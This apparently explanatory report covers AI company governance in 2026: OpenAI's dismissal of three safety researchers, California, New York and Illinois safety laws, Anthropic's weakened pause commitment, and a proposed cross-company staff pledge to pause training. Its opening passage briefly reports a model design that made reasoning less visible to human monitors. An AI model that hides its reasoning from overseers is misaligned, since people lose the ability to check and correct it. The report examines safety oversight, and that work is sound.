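OpenAI dismissed the three researchers after searching for the source of a leak. On 1 September The Information published an article about OpenAI's Astra model, which reportedly used a design that improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible to people. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.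 In September its security team called them into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The team reportedly found that they had set chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, 2026). California law restricts employers' requests for access to personal messages but makes an exception for investigations of misconduct.

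OpenAI said that the three researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not publish the specific violations or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

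The researchers replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three deny being the source of the Astra article, and say that it undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree limits on models whose reasoning people cannot monitor. Their letter and social media posts are the only public source for the reasons in this table:

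| | Reason, as the researcher reports it | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; OpenAI told him this orally and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed policies that the company was still developing |
| Wang | She had access to an executive's email | She had it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it; when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes |
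| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He was working on commitments between companies with the knowledge of directors and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

The letter's main claim is that the dismissals had a chilling effect, making employees whom OpenAI had not punished afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts. The three argued that if the company could fire someone in October for conduct that was normal in September, nobody there knew what was allowed. They asked OpenAI to set out in writing how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that it would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR.

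OpenAI instead made METR one of its embedded assessors in November, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised.

On 29 October Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats also wrote to Altman about the dismissals, asking him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They asked for answers by 13 November to 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns. Their letter cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. SB 53 may protect employees who give such warnings, but it does not require executives to act on them.

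### Was it retaliation?

The two accounts are partly compatible, since OpenAI may have dismissed Korbak for what he told METR and also regarded this as mishandling sensitive information. The main disagreement is over whether he broke the rules that applied at the time. OpenAI calls those rules clear, while the researchers say the company was writing them during the investigation. Outsiders would need to see the rules and the messages to decide, and some of the messages may no longer exist.

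The automatic deletion counts somewhat against the researchers because it left the company less able to check what they had shared, but many people who work on sensitive subjects use that setting routinely. OpenAI's refusal to give details counts somewhat against the company, although employers often keep them private for legal reasons. The reported reasons differed for each person, which could mean that OpenAI was looking for grounds to remove three outspoken employees, or equally that one leak inquiry turned up three separate problems.

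A legal claim would be difficult even if the researchers are right about the facts. SB 53 probably covers their jobs, but it does not protect reports to METR or Greenblatt. The researchers would have to show that OpenAI punished them for concerns they raised with managers or the authorities. The nurse in the Misericordia case had also helped an outside body that assessed her employer, but her complaints were partly about staffing, and she had not been accused of sharing trade secrets.

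The dismissals could frighten other employees whatever OpenAI's motive was. Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million in shares if the company dismissed her. If she thinks an informal call to an evaluator carries a 1% risk of dismissal, the call's expected cost is $20,000. If the dismissals make her think the risk is 10%, the expected cost rises to $200,000. Clear written rules, even strict ones, would lower it again because she would know which calls were safe.

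OpenAI had dismissed researchers over alleged leaks before. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, in 2024. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. The two disputes suggest that safety researchers are especially exposed to leak inquiries, perhaps because their work involves more contact with outsiders than other research does. They do not prove that OpenAI uses the inquiries to get rid of critics.

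None of the three had refused to work or threatened to resign, so their dismissal is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat people who did. According to their letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July statement on slowing AI development, and the company is not known to have dismissed anyone for signing. But organising a joint threat to resign would take many private conversations before anyone went public, and OpenAI's staff now know that the company may ask to see their phones.

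## Which safety demands a refusal could enforce

Organising a joint refusal at an AI company is risky, so staff have good reason to pick a demand they could win and then hold the company to. Past disputes suggest three questions to ask about it:

- Can the company grant it alone? NeurIPS could restore its old sanctions rule because US law did not require the wider one.
- Can the people refusing see whether the company keeps its word? OpenAI's staff only had to check who was chief executive.
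- Would granting it cost the company less than the refusal would? Elsevier kept *NeuroImage*'s fee because a cut would probably have cost it more than losing the editors did.

A refusal is unlikely to enforce a demand unless the answer to all three questions is yes. The table applies them to five demands, starting with the cheapest for the company.

| Demand | Can the company grant it alone? | Can staff see whether it keeps its word? | What it costs the company |
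|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Anyone can see the document, but only insiders can see whether the company follows it | Very little |
| Protect staff who object | Yes | Partly, because the company can give another reason for a dismissal | Some control over its secrets |
| Let outside evaluators publish | Yes | Yes, because evaluators know when the company stops them | Embarrassment and some confidential information |
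| Cancel a contract or deployment | Yes, though a rival may take the contract | Usually, unless the contract is secret | Anything from a few million dollars to a government's custom |
| Pause training | Only for its own models | Only the people close to the computers can | Perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a month |

Staff who want protection from retaliation would do better to ask for specific rules than for a general promise. If OpenAI had already published rules on which outside organisations staff could talk to, and about what, colleagues could have checked its dismissal of the three safety researchers against those rules. Staff could also ask for a right to appeal to someone outside management.

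The right of evaluators to publish is probably the most promising of the five demands. Granting it would delay a release much less than a pause would, and an evaluator that can describe the limits of its access can expose a broken promise without leaking anything. Publication also makes other promises easier to check. Anthropic and OpenAI have already granted much of this right, so the remaining dispute is over who decides what to redact.

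One demand Anthropic's staff could make is a formal outside review of every risk report, which would be a modest request because the reviewers have only 30 days to comment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's current safety framework, describes a procedure in which outside reviewers see an almost complete report and say publicly whether the redactions are reasonable. But Anthropic has to hold such a review only if its own leaders judge that the redactions hide something important in a report on a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, requests one. A review requested by the Trust may be private.

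The consequences of cancelling a contract range from losing about $9 million, as with Project Maven, to the kind of punishment the Pentagon imposed on Anthropic. Staff who get a contract cancelled change what their own company does, but the customer may buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did.

### What state laws already require

Staff in the United States no longer need to refuse work to get a safety framework published. Three states have passed laws that apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The main duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (part of SB 53), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

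| Duty of a large developer | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and comply with it | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Publish and justify any important change | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | Within 30 days |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Pay for an independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
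| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The framework must explain how the company decides that a model might be able to cause a catastrophe, what it does about the danger, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover models used only internally. With each major new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. All three laws ban materially false or misleading statements about whether a company follows its framework.

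Lawmakers in California and New York cut an audit requirement from their AI safety bills. California's would have started in 2030, according to an analysis for the state legislature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the change in New York. Illinois kept its requirement, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two laws. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must be given access to unredacted documents, although the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report, with redactions.

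Staff could ask a company to start these audits a year early. This would cost the company little, since it would have to pay for them in 2028 anyway, and outsiders could easily see whether the audits had started.

None of the three laws specifies which abilities are too dangerous or when a company must stop training. The company writes its own framework, and the auditor checks whether the company followed it. If the company weakens the framework and publishes its reasons within 30 days, the auditor checks the weaker version. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is about eight minutes of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, far less than the company would lose from a month's delay. A lawsuit by a state attorney general might do more damage, because customers would hear about it. Researchers can therefore still win concessions by refusing, but now mainly on what the framework contains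 and how easily the company can change it.

### How companies revise their frameworks

Anthropic has revised its framework often, and the revisions are unusually easy to follow in its changelog. The first version, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready.

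In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The same revision added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, so it did not only weaken the policy. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. In May 2025, the same month it first applied one of its security standards to a model, it narrowed that standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by ordinary users was the greater danger.

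The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the company could not make a strong public case for joint action. Second, governments had moved more slowly on safety than it had hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it would need for future models might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

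Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company that must pause when its model reaches a threshold has an incentive to decide that the model has not reached it. Staff who want a promise to "pause if the tests show X" should therefore also ask for an outside evaluator to judge the tests.

Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, were worried at first. They thought the old promise had discouraged companies from releasing unsafe models, because the public would have noticed if a company broke it. They also feared that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. They became more positive after a closer look, because Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards and would now publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models. They think it is better to admit that a promise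 is unrealistic than to keep it only on paper.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Anthropic's defenders can cite an escape clause in the old framework, but according to Williams and Freund, the 2023 clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version broadened it to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic had thus weakened the promise before removing it, and few people outside the company noticed.

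Anthropic's main competitors have attached similar conditions to their safety commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind has written that its use of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

Under its current policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead, with no competitor about to build a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic would then have to match. Anthropic itself decides whether either situation exists. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

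A threshold's wording can decide whether it ever takes effect. Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a speed-up counts only if the overall pace rises. Suppose slower growth in hiring and computing would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools doubled it back to its previous level. This would not count as a speed-up, even though the tools were responsible for half of the progress. Anthropic said it wants to detect runaway acceleration. Someone worried about how much of the research humans still control might want a different threshold.

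Staff are better placed than outsiders to notice such changes. At least 200 employees see each risk report unredacted, and any employee can report a breach of the policy anonymously. But in the same revision Anthropic stopped promising the unredacted version to all its regular staff, saying some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. Staff also have no vote on changes to the policy, which the chief executive and the officer responsible for it propose and the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Staff could ask for the trust to have a veto, or for several months' notice before the policy is weakened, which would give them time to organise.

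### The race objection

Anthropic justified dropping its commitment to pause by arguing that a company that stops alone does not make the world safer. It argued that developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace, while the company that stopped would lose the money and influence it needs for safety research. An Anthropic executive quoted by Semafor said it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem across the industry.

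The objection is serious, but it is weaker for a company with a long lead, as Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy. A unilateral pause might also alarm governments enough to make them restrain everyone, and Williams and Freund thought it could have had some such effect. Companies also benefit from the argument, since it gives them a reason to carry on with what they would want to do anyway.

Staff can also make it harder for a company to pause on its own. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online essay written after the OpenAI crisis of 2023, predicts that a pause would leave many employees with little to do, and that they might threaten to leave together for competitors. That threat would be weaker if the competitors had also paused.

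An invented example shows why the objection is hard to answer from inside one company. Companies A and B each decide whether to pause training for six months. Their payoffs combine profit with the value their leaders place on safety. If a company's staff refuse to work, this lowers its payoff by 7 if it continues training and by nothing if it pauses. In each pair, A's payoff comes first.

| | Nobody refuses | Only A's staff refuse | Staff at both refuse |
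|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| A pauses, B continues | −4, 6 | −4, 6 | −4, −1 |
| A continues, B pauses | 6, −4 | −1, −4 | −1, −4 |
| Both continue | 2, 2 | −5, 2 | −5, −5 |

If nobody refuses, each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and get 2, although each would get 4 if they paused together. If only A's staff refuse, A pauses as they demanded, but B still does better by continuing, so A falls behind. If staff at both companies refuse, each company does better by pausing, whatever the other does, so both pause and get 4.

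A pledge that binds company A's staff only if enough of company B's staff also sign would keep A from pausing alone. It would also give both companies a result they prefer to racing, so leaders who say they would slow down if others did might not resist it much. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer both signed the July statement asking for the means to slow AI development.

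A weak refusal can sustain a joint pause only if each company trusts the other to stop, while a strong one works without trust. If a refusal lowered each company's payoff from continuing by only 3, neither would gain by breaking a joint pause, because continuing alone would bring 6 − 3 = 3, less than the 4 from pausing together. But a company that expected its rival to continue would get −1 by continuing too and −4 by pausing, so it would continue.

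### A proposal for a staff pledge

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, published in May 2026, proposes a pledge to stop working on more capable models for a fixed number of months if enough employees at every frontier developer sign. Signers could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal doesn't specify how long the pause would last or how many signatures it would require, and suggests first surveying staff to find out what they would accept.

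A website would check each signer's employment and keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. Until then, it would publish the number of signers at each company without naming the companies. The idea came from an agreement among biologists to stop work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. That field had no product on the market, so the biologists gave up much less money than AI researchers would.

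The proposal lists several obstacles. It has no way to confirm that someone works at a company without risking that the employer finds out, which matters more since OpenAI asked staff to show their phones. Employees could lose their jobs, and those on American H-1B visas would then have about 60 days to find a new sponsor. Staff in China might also face government scrutiny. The author was unable to run the project and offered the idea to anyone willing to take it up, but nobody appears to have opened such a pledge for signatures.

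Requiring enough signers at every company is the safest rule for participants but makes the pledge very unlikely to take effect. The proposal lists seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each independently had a 60% chance of reaching the required number, the chance of all seven reaching it would be less than 3% (0.6^7). With three companies, it would be about 22%. Success at one company would probably encourage staff elsewhere and raise these chances somewhat, but a pledge that required as few companies as possible would still be much easier to organise.

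A smaller demand would be for companies to make conditional promises. In an essay that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. Staff at OpenAI and Google could ask their employers to publish the same statement. Each company could do so alone, everyone could see whether it had, and it would not have to change anything until the others acted. One promise would not slow anything by itself, but each further promise would give companies less reason to say that they can't stop because their rivals won't. An actual agreement between the companies would raise the antitrust problem that Lawfare's article also discusses.

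### Checking a pause and dealing with other countries

Each company in a joint pause would need to know that the other had stopped. Signers could see which of their own colleagues were still working on new models, but they could not see what the other company was doing. Outsiders could tell from electricity use that a data centre was busy, but not whether it was training a new model or serving customers. A company could also stop its large training runs while continuing small experiments that would improve its next model.

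Outside evaluators could check more if they had records of what a company's computers are doing, which would show whether a large run was under way. METR already has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. With those records, it could tell each company's staff whether the other had stopped, without revealing how either one trains its models. Neither arrangement is known to include this access. Staff who wanted a joint pause could ask for it beforehand, and granting it would burden the companies far less than pausing.

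Small experiments and the option of doing only safety research would still be hard to police. Work that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful, so signers would need to agree in advance on what counted as safety research.

Developers that do not join a pause would gain on those that do. If a follower is four months behind and keeps working at the same pace, the leaders would still be ahead after a three-month pause but two months behind after a six-month one. One reader of the proposal estimated that developers such as Meta and xAI were two to five months behind, and concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI. If the lead is that short, a pledge limited to two or three companies could provide a few months for testing but not a lasting halt.

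The companies would also resist more strongly. In the example above, if a third developer's progress reduced the value of a joint pause from 4 to 1, A and B would each prefer to keep racing for 2. Staff at both companies could still force a pause, but it would leave their employers worse off instead of helping them reach an outcome both prefer.

Chinese developers are the hardest to include, because their staff would probably risk more by campaigning in public than British or American staff would. The NeurIPS boycott shows that Chinese institutions can organise a refusal within days, but national scientific societies organised it to defend Chinese companies. A pause in China would probably have to come from the government or similar bodies, so American and British staff could do more to bring one about by pressing their own governments to negotiate than by waiting for signatures from Alibaba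 and DeepSeek.
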